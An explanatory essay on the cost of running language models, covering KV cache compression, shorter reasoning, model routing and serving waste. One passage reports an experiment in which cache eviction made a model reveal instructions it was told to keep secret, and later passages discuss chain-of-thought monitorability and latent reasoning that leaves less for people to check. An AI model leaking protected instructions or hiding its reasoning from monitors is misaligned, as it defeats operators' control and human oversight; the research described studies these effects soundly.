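Epoch AI estimates that if all the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Output falls by a factor of 40 when input grows by a factor of 16. This matters most for agents, since an average coding request has about 25,000 input tokens and a long session can reach several hundred thousand.

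The table uses Epoch AI's formulas to extend the one-rack example to the longer input. It gives the time in milliseconds for one request with 1,000 output tokens.

| | 8,000 input tokens | 128,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input: multiplying by the weights | 0.7 | 11 |
| Input: attention arithmetic | 0.3 | about 80 |
| Output: multiplying by the weights | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Output: attention arithmetic | 0.2 | 3 |
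| Output: reading the cache | 0.5 | 7.8 |

If the server processes the whole input from scratch, attention over the input takes far longer than anything else, because each token draws on all the tokens before it and the work grows with the square of the length. An agent that continues from a stored cache avoids most of the work in the first two rows. It then spends the most time reading the cache, which takes almost 90 times as long as multiplying by the weights.

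A large cache also limits how many requests fit in memory. Alongside the weights of Kimi K2.6, the rack can hold about 2,900 requests of 128,000 tokens each, but a server with eight H100s can hold only about 30.

Methods of compression differ in which of these costs they reduce:

| | Storage | Reading per output token | Attention arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing or shrinking keys and values | Less | Less | Same or more |
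| Fewer bits per number | Less | Less | Usually the same |
| Discarding or condensing entries | Less | Less | Less |
| Reading only selected entries | Slightly more | Less | Less |
| Fixed-size state in most layers | Less | Less | Less |

### Sharing and shrinking keys and values

Attention runs in parallel in several "heads", each with its own queries. In the original design, each head also has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values, so a layer with 64 query heads and eight key-value heads stores an eighth as many.

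Multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses, compresses the memory further. For each token, a layer stores one list of 512 numbers from which it could rebuild the keys and values of every head, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. The software avoids rebuilding them for every output token by merging that step into the matrices that produce the queries and the output. Each head then works directly with the 512-number list instead of a 128-number key. Epoch AI calculates that attention during decode then takes three to four times as much arithmetic. The method therefore reduces memory traffic but adds arithmetic, as speculative decoding does.

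A model can also merge neighbouring tokens into one entry, or let several layers use the same entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that does both. It has 40 layers, and every layer keeps full detail for the last 128 tokens. The first two layers see nothing else. The next 18 form three groups of six, and each group shares one set of entries, with two tokens merged into each entry by a learned weighted average. The last 20 layers all share one set, with one entry per token. That makes

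3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token

Each entry consists of 512 numbers, which take up 288 bytes, and a short search key, which takes up 68 bytes. Multiplying the total of 356 bytes by 2.5 gives 890 bytes, which is 437 times smaller than the cache of the company's first model and about four times smaller than that of the previous Flash model.

DeepSeek trained the model in this format from the start, so there is no uncompressed version to compare it with, and it is hard to tell how much ability is lost. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 74.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, slightly above the 73.5 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has three times as many parameters. On LongBench-V2, a test of long texts, it scored only 45.2 percent, compared with 51.5 for V4-Pro and 44.7 for the older Flash model. The compressed cache may partly explain the gap with V4-Pro, but the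 larger model also did better on some short tasks, so size could explain it too.

The same design also reduces the computation needed to process input. The keys and values for the last 20 layers come from the output of the 20th layer, so most input tokens can skip the upper half of the network. The model uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token.

### Storing each number in fewer bits

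Like activations, the numbers in the cache appear while the model is running, so the method has to round them at once.

KIVI, an early method, rounds keys and values differently. A few positions in each key's list of numbers hold unusually large values for almost every token, so KIVI uses a separate scale for each position when rounding keys. When rounding values, it uses a separate scale for each token.

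*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) avoids the outliers by randomly rotating each list of numbers. The rotation spreads any large number over all the positions, and the rotated numbers behave like nearly independent draws from a bell curve, so the best rounding levels can be worked out in advance. A second step stores a rough record of the remaining error, using one bit per number, which keeps the products of queries and keys from being systematically too high or too low.

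They also proved how close the first step comes to the best possible result. For lists with no structure to exploit, the smallest possible average squared error is the same as for rounding weights.

| Bits per number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboQuant's error | 36% | 11.7% | 3% | 0.9% |
| Smallest possible error | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The error is never more than 2.7 times the minimum possible. Since each extra bit cuts that minimum to a quarter, a perfect method could save only about half a bit per number when each number is stored in 2 or 3 bits. In tests on language models, Zandieh and colleagues found no loss of quality at 3.5 bits per number and a slight loss at 2.5.

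Real caches do have structure, however, so methods that exploit it can beat this limit. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, use the approach behind JPEG images. They transform the numbers so that they no longer predict one another, then give more bits to those that vary more:

bits for a number = ½ · log₂(its variance / λ), or none if its variance is below λ

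The threshold λ sets the total size. A number with 16 times the variance of another gets two more bits. Each variance is weighted by how much an error in that number would change the output of attention. With two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy stayed close to the original at 5.8-fold compression, or about 2.8 bits per number. KIVI and two other methods each lost accuracy on at least one test.

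*D-Quant* (2026) compresses the cache to 2.26 bits per number. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 86.5 percent with the compressed cache and 87.3 percent without compression. Other low-bit methods did reasonably well on short texts but got rapidly worse as the texts grew, so a result at 4,000 tokens is a poor guide to agent work. One bit per number seems to be too few for now. *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports a sharp fall in RULER scores when both keys and values are stored at one bit per number.

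The best designs already make most of this saving. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores its shared entries in 4 bits per number, or 4.5 including scales, after training the model to tolerate the rounding. Going to 2.26 bits would halve that part of the cache. But the evidence that this is harmless comes from ordinary keys and values in small models, and DeepSeek's entries have already been compressed in two other ways. DeepSeek kept 8 bits for the most recent 128 tokens because they were sensitive to rounding.

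### Discarding and condensing earlier text

Eviction deletes the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. H2O adds up the attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with the most recent ones. SnapKV keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most, since the end often contains the question. KVzip is meant to keep the cache useful for any question, so it retains the entries the model needs to reconstruct the original text. Other methods merge similar entries instead of deleting them.

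These methods work on models that are already trained, but they hurt some tasks much more than others. *RDKV* (2026) gives results for SnapKV on an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model with about 128 entries left per layer. The average score over 16 tests fell from 30.3 to 26.2. The score on trivia questions fell only from 87.8 to 86.1, but the score for sorting questions into categories by following examples in the prompt fell from 69 to 41. Trivia questions often need just one passage, or nothing beyond what the model already knows, while the sorting task needs many examples at once.

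A short cache can hold new keys and values instead of entries kept from the original. Cartridges trains such a cache directly. A model generates questions and conversations about a long document, and training adjusts the cache until the model answers as if the whole document were in its context. Each document needs its own training run, so the method is worthwhile only when many requests use the same text, such as a lab's main code base. Attention matching avoids most of the work of training by solving for a small set of keys and values that reproduces the outputs of attention on sample queries.

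### Reading only selected entries

Sparse attention keeps every entry but reads only a few for each new token. In DeepSeek's version, each entry has a short search key. For each new token, a small component called an indexer scores every entry by comparing a query with its search key, and full attention then uses only the entries with the highest scores.

Selection saves no storage, and the search keys even add some. Sharing entries between layers, on the other hand, saves storage but not reading, since each layer still has to look at the shared entries. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs both. The following estimates use its published dimensions for a context of one million tokens:

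| Data read for each output token | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Main entries | 8.4 GB | 0.006 GB |
| Search keys | – | 0.17 GB |

Each layer attends to only 512 selected entries, however long the text is. Almost all the remaining traffic comes from scanning the search keys. Four layers must scan the keys for the full text. Most other layers reuse an earlier layer's selection, but four make a new selection from only 16,384 candidates that an earlier layer picked.

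Selection also removes most of the attention arithmetic, which using fewer bits per number would not do. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lengthening the context from 4,000 to one million tokens raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter. But the indexer can miss an entry the model needs. DeepSeek found no systematic loss in its own tests but warns that selection errors could still reduce the model's abilities in untested cases. A missed entry stays in memory, so the indexer can still select it for a later token, which is impossible once an entry has been evicted.

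### Replacing most of the cache with a fixed-size state

Linear attention does away with the growing list of entries. Each head keeps a table of numbers, S, and adds every new key k and value v to it:

S ← S + v · kᵀ

output = S · q

The table stays the same size however long the text gets. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet add rules for fading or overwriting its old contents. A table of 128 × 128 numbers takes up as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens in an ordinary head of the same width.

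The weakness of this design follows from the formula. Suppose all keys have length 1 and the query matches the key of token j exactly. The output is then

output = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) · vᵢ, summed over all other tokens i

The first term is the right answer and the other terms are interference. The interference is zero if all the keys are perpendicular to each other, but a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions. *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026) notes that retrieval therefore gets rapidly worse once the number of tokens exceeds roughly the key's dimension. Ordinary attention avoids this because its exponential weighting gives a slightly better match much more weight.

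Experiments show the same dependence on size. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), models had to recall the value paired with a given key. Linear-attention models needed a larger state to reach 90 percent accuracy as the number of pairs grew, while ordinary attention was almost perfect throughout. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) also found that the number of pairs a model can recall grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state, and that adding parameters elsewhere makes little difference.

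Some failures of recall come from training instead. In that study, changing only the last 20 percent of training improved recall at the same state size. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), an apparent limit of the architecture disappeared when the training data changed. The researchers suspect that training causes most such failures when the number of items is within the state's capacity. Beyond that capacity, they still expect a model to need attention.

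Developers combine fixed-state layers with full attention. Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear use three fixed-state layers for every layer of full attention, so only a quarter of their layers have a growing cache. Earlier work cited in *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) found that one full-attention layer for every three to six fixed-state layers was enough to match the recall of an ordinary transformer.

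The attention layers in hybrid models seem to do nearly all of the retrieval. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested this by letting a hybrid model read a text, then erasing either the KV cache or the fixed-size state before asking about the text. The researchers concluded that the model can't retrieve particular items from the state. If so, developers can't remove the last attention layers without losing exact recall, and hybrids reduce memory use about four- to sevenfold. A hybrid that used Kimi K2.6's format and kept a quarter of the attention layers would store about 9 kilobytes per token, ten times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

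### What theory rules out

The counting argument that limits how many facts fit in a model's weights also applies to a fixed-size state. No model can reliably copy arbitrary text that contains more information than its state can hold, because some different texts would leave it in the same state.

This limit certainly exists, but it is far away. A model with 48 fixed-state layers, 32 heads in each and 16 bits per number would have a state of about 400 million bits, while a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000 contain only 17 million bits. Interference makes recall fail long before the state runs out of bits, so better ways of writing to the state could in principle allow much more to be recalled.

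For attention itself, Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that the cache has to grow with the text. Any method that closely approximates the output of attention for every possible input, with at least 90 percent reliability, needs memory of at least

constant × d · min(n, e^d) bits

where n is the number of tokens and d the number of dimensions. With 128 dimensions, e^d is astronomically large, so the memory must grow in proportion to n.

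The proof uses the cache as a storage device. Alice has a table of n × d random bits and feeds its rows into the model as values, each with a key almost perpendicular to all the others. She passes the compressed cache to Bob. To read row i, Bob sends a query that points along key i and is long enough that nearly all the attention goes to that row. Bob can recover every bit of the table this way, so the compressed cache must contain the whole table, which can't be compressed because its bits are random.

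The result rules out a cache that stops growing, but not one that is many times smaller. It gives no useful value for the constant, and the table in the proof holds only one bit per number, while an ordinary cache uses 16 bits for the value and 16 for the key. The proof also relies on the assumptions that the contents are arbitrary, that any entry could be the target, and that attention is sharp enough to single one out. But text written by people repeats itself, and much of it is predictable from the rest. A model also doesn't need to reproduce the output of attention exactly to give the right answer.

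Whether a method can exploit this depends on what information it has about later questions. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026) proved in *The risk of KV cache compression* that if attention can single out individual tokens, a method with no information about future queries cannot reliably do better than keeping a random sample, however repetitive the text is. The error can be much smaller if the method has information about which queries are likely. A text with one important sentence among thousands of irrelevant ones is then easy to compress, but a long list of unrelated items is still hard to compress if any of them might come up.

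The first case is also a common test of long-context models, called the needle-in-a-haystack test. Good results on it are weak evidence that an agent will do well when it may later need any line of a file it has read.

### What agents lose

An agent's context contains instructions from the start of the task, the results of many tool calls and notes on earlier decisions. Which of these the agent needs can change from one step to the next, so a method that ranks tokens by recent attention may discard some just before they are needed.

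Compression can make a model ignore instructions even in a short prompt. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods, including H2O and SnapKV, on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The prompts contained several instructions, and a program could check whether the model had followed each one. As compression increased, the models kept following some instructions and completely ignored others, with no sign in the output that anything was missing.

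In one experiment, the prompt first told the model to keep its instructions secret and then gave it a task. With a compressed cache, the model revealed the instructions when a user asked for them, but it still did the task well, so an average task score would not have shown the failure. The eviction methods had deleted more of the first instruction than of the second. When the researchers swapped the order of the two instructions, the model followed the task instruction less well.

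Deleting the same share of each instruction and protecting a few important words by hand each reduced the problem. Newer methods for agents include similar protection. *ActKV* (2026) never compresses the system prompt or the task description. *StepKV* (2026) waits until the agent has finished a step of reasoning, then ranks whole steps as well as single tokens. On questions that require several searches, StepKV kept much more of the original accuracy than H2O, especially when the cache was very small.

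Results from many-turn tests support the same conclusion. *AgentKV* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on tool use, carrying the compressed cache from turn to turn. Its method outperformed other eviction methods most in long conversations, where old instructions and tool results stayed relevant. In tasks where the agent kept notes outside its context, which made it less dependent on an accurate cache, the differences between methods were often too small to measure.

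Accuracy losses can be small when the method fits the task. *CommitKV* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model working with images and tools lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy when its cache was limited to 512 tokens. But nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and tasks much shorter than a research project. *IntentKV* (2026), which deals with changes in what the user wants from turn to turn, leaves models of 70 billion parameters or more to future work.

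Building compression into training looks safer than eviction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 74.2 percent of the agent tasks on DeepSWE, while its predecessor solved 54.4 percent with a cache four times as large. Better training data explains much of that gain, so compression may still have hurt performance, but a model can do long agent tasks well with less than a kilobyte of cache per token.

### What is left beyond the best designs

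The memory of context is still far larger than the information in the text, so that information does not limit compression yet. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores about 7,100 bits for each token. A server could keep only the text and recompute the rest, but the arithmetic would cost far more than the memory it saved.

It seems plausible that known methods could shrink storage a further two- to fourfold, but this is a guess. Storing the main entries in 2.26 bits per number would reduce the cache from 890 to about 530 bytes per token. If the 18 lower layers also shared a single set of entries instead of three, and the upper layers merged pairs of tokens as the lower ones do, the cache would shrink to about 210 bytes per token. Nobody has published a test of this combination, and each step could make recall worse.

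The effect on cost would be smaller, because the model already reads so little of what it stores. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads roughly 35 megabytes of cache per output token. On the ideal rack, that takes 0.06 microseconds, about as long as the arithmetic for the same token, so reading less would save almost nothing. With the hardware efficiencies Epoch AI measured, reading takes a little over twice as long as the arithmetic, and removing it entirely would cut the cost of decode by a little over half. At a million tokens, the potential saving is larger, and most of it would come from reading less during the search, since scanning the search keys accounts for over 90 percent of the reading.

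Models with older designs have much more room for compression. With a context of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 reads 4.5 gigabytes of cache per output token, about 130 times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. How much the leading closed models could still save is unknown, because their developers don't publish the format of their caches. If they already use something like DeepSeek's design, they have already made most of the saving.

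Compressing the cache does not remove the arithmetic needed to process new text. On the ideal rack, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs at least 2.8 milliseconds of arithmetic to process 128,000 new input tokens, but only 0.06 milliseconds of cache reading to write 1,000 tokens afterwards. For an agent that keeps opening new files, a smaller cache would therefore save much less than reading fewer tokens.

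## How many fewer tokens can a task take?

A token that a model never reads or writes requires no arithmetic, memory traffic or cache space. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models that reason before they answer on nine sets of tasks. Reasoning made up most of the output overall, and as much as 97.9 percent of it for some models on one knowledge test.

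### Why models write long chains of reasoning

A model can learn to reason at length without being told to. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the text leading up to it. The model still learned to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct its own mistakes, because attempts that did so were right more often. This reward doesn't discourage length, since a correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 500 tokens or 10,000.

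Some of the text that models write while reasoning is useful. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that turning on reasoning in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters raised its score from 53.0 to 77.1 percent and its token use from 1,943 to 8,728 per question. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, found that token use grows roughly exponentially with a question's difficulty in almost every model.

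Much of the rest is waste. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that 6,023 responses contained an average of 106 words such as "wait" and "but" each, which often led the model to repeat reasoning it had already done. In mid-2025, the AI company Nous Research gave two open models the same school competition problem about apple trees. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b used 268, according to the company's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*. gpt-oss-120b reasoned in clipped phrases with little formatting and checked its result far fewer times.

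### Training a model to be brief

The simplest remedy is to charge the model for every token during reinforcement learning:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, with λ set to 0.005. On school mathematics problems, the average answer shrank from 78 tokens to 29, but accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. Accuracy fell because the formula gave the shorter answers a higher average reward, 0.356 − 0.147, or 0.21, compared with 0.539 − 0.392, or 0.15, before training. At this setting, the penalty for 200 tokens cancels the reward for a right answer, which is very harsh even for a small model.

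Better penalties depend on what the tokens are for. One option is to penalize length only in correct answers, so that a wrong answer scores no better for being short. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the penalty is higher for problems it usually gets right. It also describes L1, which puts an instruction such as "Think for n tokens" in the prompt and trains the model to follow it.

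A penalty can also apply to individual reasoning steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalizing the whole answer cut its length by 56 percent but lowered accuracy by 3.9 percent on MATH-500. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps preserved accuracy and used an average of 4,676 tokens. Penalizing less useful steps more heavily gave the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, a quarter fewer.

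Early stopping needs no new training. The software interrupts the reasoning at intervals, prompts the model for an answer, and ends the reasoning once several trial answers agree. The trial answers use some tokens, and the reasoning will also end early if the model settles early on a wrong answer.

Many models now let the user choose how much effort the model puts in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that, with the same harness, the largest size, Sol, did better on a test of agents at low effort than GPT-5.5 did at high effort. But it takes a large test to show that a cheaper setting is just as accurate. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) compared reasoning settings for the same model on 30 competition problems, with five attempts at each. It detected no difference in accuracy, but could not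 rule out a difference of up to 4.67 percentage points.

### The FrontierMath comparison

Newer generations of models save far more tokens than a better penalty does. Epoch AI compared two models that each scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December 2025, or 8.6 times fewer.

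The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token was nearly three times as expensive. At GPT-5.2's list price of $14 per million output tokens, its run cost about $70, so the o4-mini run cost roughly $200. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model, so the higher price could reflect a bigger model that takes more chip time per token, a larger margin or both. The 8.6-fold figure overstates the gain in efficiency if each token took more chip time, and the threefold figure understates it if the margin grew.

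Some developers have cut token use more than others. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Sonnet 3.7's. Nous Research found in 2025 that closed models had become more concise from one version to the next, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's open models had become wordier. The open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones on similar questions, so their token use probably had more room to fall.

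### Doing more in a single pass

A model can also save tokens by solving more of the problem before it writes anything. To measure this, researchers make the model answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested Claude Opus 4.5 this way on fairly easy competition mathematics, and the model got 45 percent right. When the prompt also contained meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, the score rose to 51 percent. Filler did not help models from before 2024.

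Filler tokens let the model work at more positions in parallel, but they don't add layers, so they can't help it do more steps in sequence. They are cheap because the server processes them during prefill.

The ability to reason without written steps seems to come mainly from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at this, and that some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Epoch AI had suggested earlier that more reinforcement learning does little to increase the number of steps a model can fit into each pass.

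The effect on cost depends on how the developer lowers the perplexity. Better training data can lower it without making the model larger, so every token saved reduces the cost of the task. A larger model costs more per token. If it takes twice the chip time per token and needs a third as many tokens, the task becomes 1.5 times cheaper, but if it needs half as many, the cost stays the same. None of these studies shows how many tokens a real task saves for a given improvement in perplexity.

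Shorter written reasoning also gives people less to check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes checking a model's reasoning as an imperfect but promising way to catch misbehaviour.

### Reasoning in hidden states

When a model writes a token, it reduces thousands of internal numbers to one choice from its vocabulary. In latent reasoning, the model skips this reduction and feeds the internal numbers back in as its next input. *Selective Latent Thinking* presents this as a better way to shorten reasoning than a length penalty, and compresses only parts of the chain of reasoning. Looped transformers also keep intermediate results as internal numbers between passes. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

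A hidden step takes a full pass through the layers, with the same arithmetic and weight reads as a written token, so latent reasoning saves money only if one hidden step replaces several tokens. It also works poorly with speculative decoding, because a draft model can guess the next word exactly but is very unlikely to do the same for a list of thousands of numbers. Counting only tokens can therefore make a model that reasons this way look cheaper than it is.

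### What sets a minimum

Some calculations consist of steps that have to happen in order. If a task needs T such steps and the model can do at most d of them between one written token and the next, then

tokens written ≥ T / d

*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a way to estimate a quantity like d. It builds on a Google DeepMind measure, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can run without passing through readable text. As a rough illustration, if a model has 64 layers and does one step in each, a task with 64,000 unavoidable steps takes at least 1,000 tokens. Looping every token through the layers four times would cut the minimum to 250 tokens, but the chip would still run a layer 64,000 times.

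The inequality is certain, but T is unknown for almost any practical task. Two models reached the same answer to the apple-tree problem, but one response was eleven times as long as the other, which suggests that current models are often far above the minimum. An agent can also get around the limit by writing a short program and running it on an ordinary processor. This works for simulations and searches, but not for tasks that require judgement.

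The text a task requires sets a firmer minimum. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single output token, while a software project needs at least as many tokens as a concise version of the code. The model also has to read its instructions, the relevant files and the results of its tools, although agent software can trim some of this input.

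The table shows how much this matters at GPT-5.2's list prices, which Chen and colleagues give as $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Each task has 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, with no discount for stored input.

| Input tokens | Full reasoning | One-tenth of the reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.2 cents | 2.8 cents | 1.6 cents |
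| 25,000 | 18.4 cents | 7.0 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 200,000 | 49.0 cents | 37.7 cents | 36.4 cents |

Cutting the reasoning to a tenth reduces the cost of a short question by a factor of five, but the cost of a task with 200,000 tokens of input by a factor of only 1.3. An automated researcher reads a lot of code and many experiment logs, so its work is closer to the task in the last row. Shorter reasoning would therefore save a smaller share of the cost in research than on mathematics benchmarks, where the input is a few lines.

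### When a cheap model uses more tokens

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run if it uses more tokens to reason. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of models, and in 21.8 percent of the comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78 percent lower than GPT-5.2's, but running it on all nine sets of tasks cost $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash used about six times as many reasoning tokens. On one competition problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749.

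Such differences have causes other than model size. GPT-5 Mini used fewer reasoning tokens than GPT-5.2 and cost $53 in total. The researchers also ran every model at its full reasoning capability instead of matching their scores, so the figures measure how much the models write rather than how much they need to write for a given result. Qwen3.8-27B's score halved without reasoning, which is better evidence that small models compensate for their size by writing more.

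### Sending easy steps to cheaper models

An operator can use a small model for easy requests and keep a large one for the rest. A router makes the choice in advance. In a cascade, which *MemBoost* (2026) describes as a common pattern, the small model tries first and the request goes to the large one only if confidence in the answer is low. Relative to using the large model for everything, a cascade costs

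c + (1 − s)

where c is the small model's cost as a fraction of the large one's and s is the share of requests that the small model handles. If c is 0.1 and s is 70 percent, the total is 0.4, a 2.5-fold saving. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, put the range in published systems at roughly twofold to fivefold. With the same c, a fivefold saving would require the small model to handle 90 percent of requests.

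The formula assumes all requests are equally long, but hard ones take more tokens. If the hardest 30 percent each take five times as many tokens as the others, they account for more than two-thirds of the spending, and the 2.5-fold saving shrinks to 1.3-fold. Routers also don't reliably identify hard requests. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a large comparison in which several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat simple rules. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that a good average can hide poor results for one group of requests.

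OpenAI's guide reports larger savings. On BrowseComp, a test of searching for obscure facts, GPT-5.5 scored 84.36 percent for $33.27, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model of the next generation, scored 84.04 percent for $1.33. Most of that 25-fold saving comes from newer models, and an operator could get it without a router by using Luna for the whole task. The guide's example of a start-up that extracts data from documents is closer to routing. Luna kept 98 percent of GPT-5.5's accuracy on the extraction step at one-eighteenth of the cost, though this is a customer's account in OpenAI's marketing.

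Agents gain less if they switch models in the middle of a task. One model can't normally use another's KV cache, so the large model has to process the whole context again when it takes over. Giving the small model a self-contained job, such as pulling the final scores out of a training log, avoids this because the large model only has to process the result.

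## How much do serving software and agent tooling still waste?

Switching models in the middle of a task wastes chip time, and servers also waste it when the model, number format and number of tokens stay the same. Better software can recover some of this time, but it can't use more than 100 percent of a chip.

### How far chips are from full use

Epoch AI's fit to benchmark runs put chips at 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, so the most that better software could add is

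1 / 0.65 = 1.5-fold when arithmetic is the limit

1 / 0.30 = 3.3-fold when memory is the limit

Removing the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per pass would add to the possible gain. For Kimi K2.6 with 869 requests and no speculative decoding, the delay takes up more than half of the 9.3-second cycle, which would last 1.3 seconds on an ideal rack. Larger batches spread the delay over more requests, and speculative decoding reduces the number of passes. Epoch AI's full calculation for a well-filled rack includes both, and its ideal output is only 1.6 times the realistic one.

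These figures are rough because Epoch AI used the same values for every set-up and most of the runs used less than a full rack. Without the corrections, its model overestimated speed fivefold on average, but by less at high throughput. A badly configured or half-empty server therefore has much more room for improvement than a good one.

The achievable maximum is also below 100 percent. An H100's rated memory bandwidth is 3,350 gigabytes a second, but *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) gives a measured peak of 3,089, or 92 percent. Going from 30 to 92 percent would be a 3.1-fold gain. A large cluster would probably gain less, because software can hide only part of the time spent moving data between chips.

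### Where the time goes

A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each doing one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. *Fleet* (2026) reports almost 250 kernel launches per output token for a 36-layer model. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) explains that each kernel has to finish before the next can make progress, so the GPU repeatedly stops loading weights from memory.

Part of the chip also sits idle at the end of many kernels. Each kernel divides its work into blocks, which the chip's processing units run in rounds. In an example from *KernelSight-LM* (2026), nine blocks on four units take three rounds, and three of the units sit idle in the last. The work takes a third longer than it would if it divided evenly. Monitoring tools can miss such losses. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that a GPU can look busy while doing little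 useful work.

One remedy is a megakernel, which combines all the operations for a token into one program. According to *ForgeMegakernel*, a hand-written one reaches 74 to 78 percent of an H100's bandwidth, but only for the model it was written for. *MegaOps* (2026) overlaps operations in a more general way and was on average 1.19 times faster on an H100 than vLLM, a widely used serving program. In the same study, vLLM already used most of the older chips' bandwidth when running larger models, which left little to gain. Since a single chip can do this well, much of the shortfall in Epoch AI's figure probably comes from running many chips together.

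One cause is the traffic between experts on different chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) note in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that a rack of 72 linked GPUs keeps this traffic on its fast internal links, while servers with eight GPUs have to send some of it over a slower network. Uneven load adds to the delay, because a layer finishes only when its busiest chip does. If that chip has 50 percent more work than average, the average chip is idle for a third of the time.

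Overlapping prefill with decode recovers some idle time. In the Kimi example with 869 requests, finishing all the prefill before starting decode would take 2.5 milliseconds of rack time per request, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for perfect overlap. Real servers don't reach perfect overlap because requests can share the multiplications by the weights but not the attention calculations, which take a larger share of the time in long contexts.

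The alternative is to run prefill and decode on separate chips, as Nvidia's Dynamo software does, so that the decode chips can serve a larger batch. With 4,000 requests in decode, the ideal total is 1.7 milliseconds per request, not counting the time to move the KV cache between the two sets of chips.

*Herschel* (2026) describes a production service for GLM-5.2 whose accelerators were idle for 13.8 seconds of a 25-second window while the software waited for commands. This is a single case, but it shows how much time a server can lose outside the kernels.

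### Idle hours

Idle time is an additional loss that benchmark runs don't capture, because they keep the chips supplied with requests. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from one week in June 2026. Activity rose to four or five times its baseline during the day and fell at night and at the weekend. All the sessions came from the United States, so a provider with customers worldwide would probably see smaller swings.

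*Valve* (2026) explains that services with strict speed guarantees keep spare chips for peaks in demand. Rarely used models waste even more. *ModelLess* (2026) found that releasing each GPU after a minute without requests could have freed the GPUs serving a group of these models 47.8 percent of the time.

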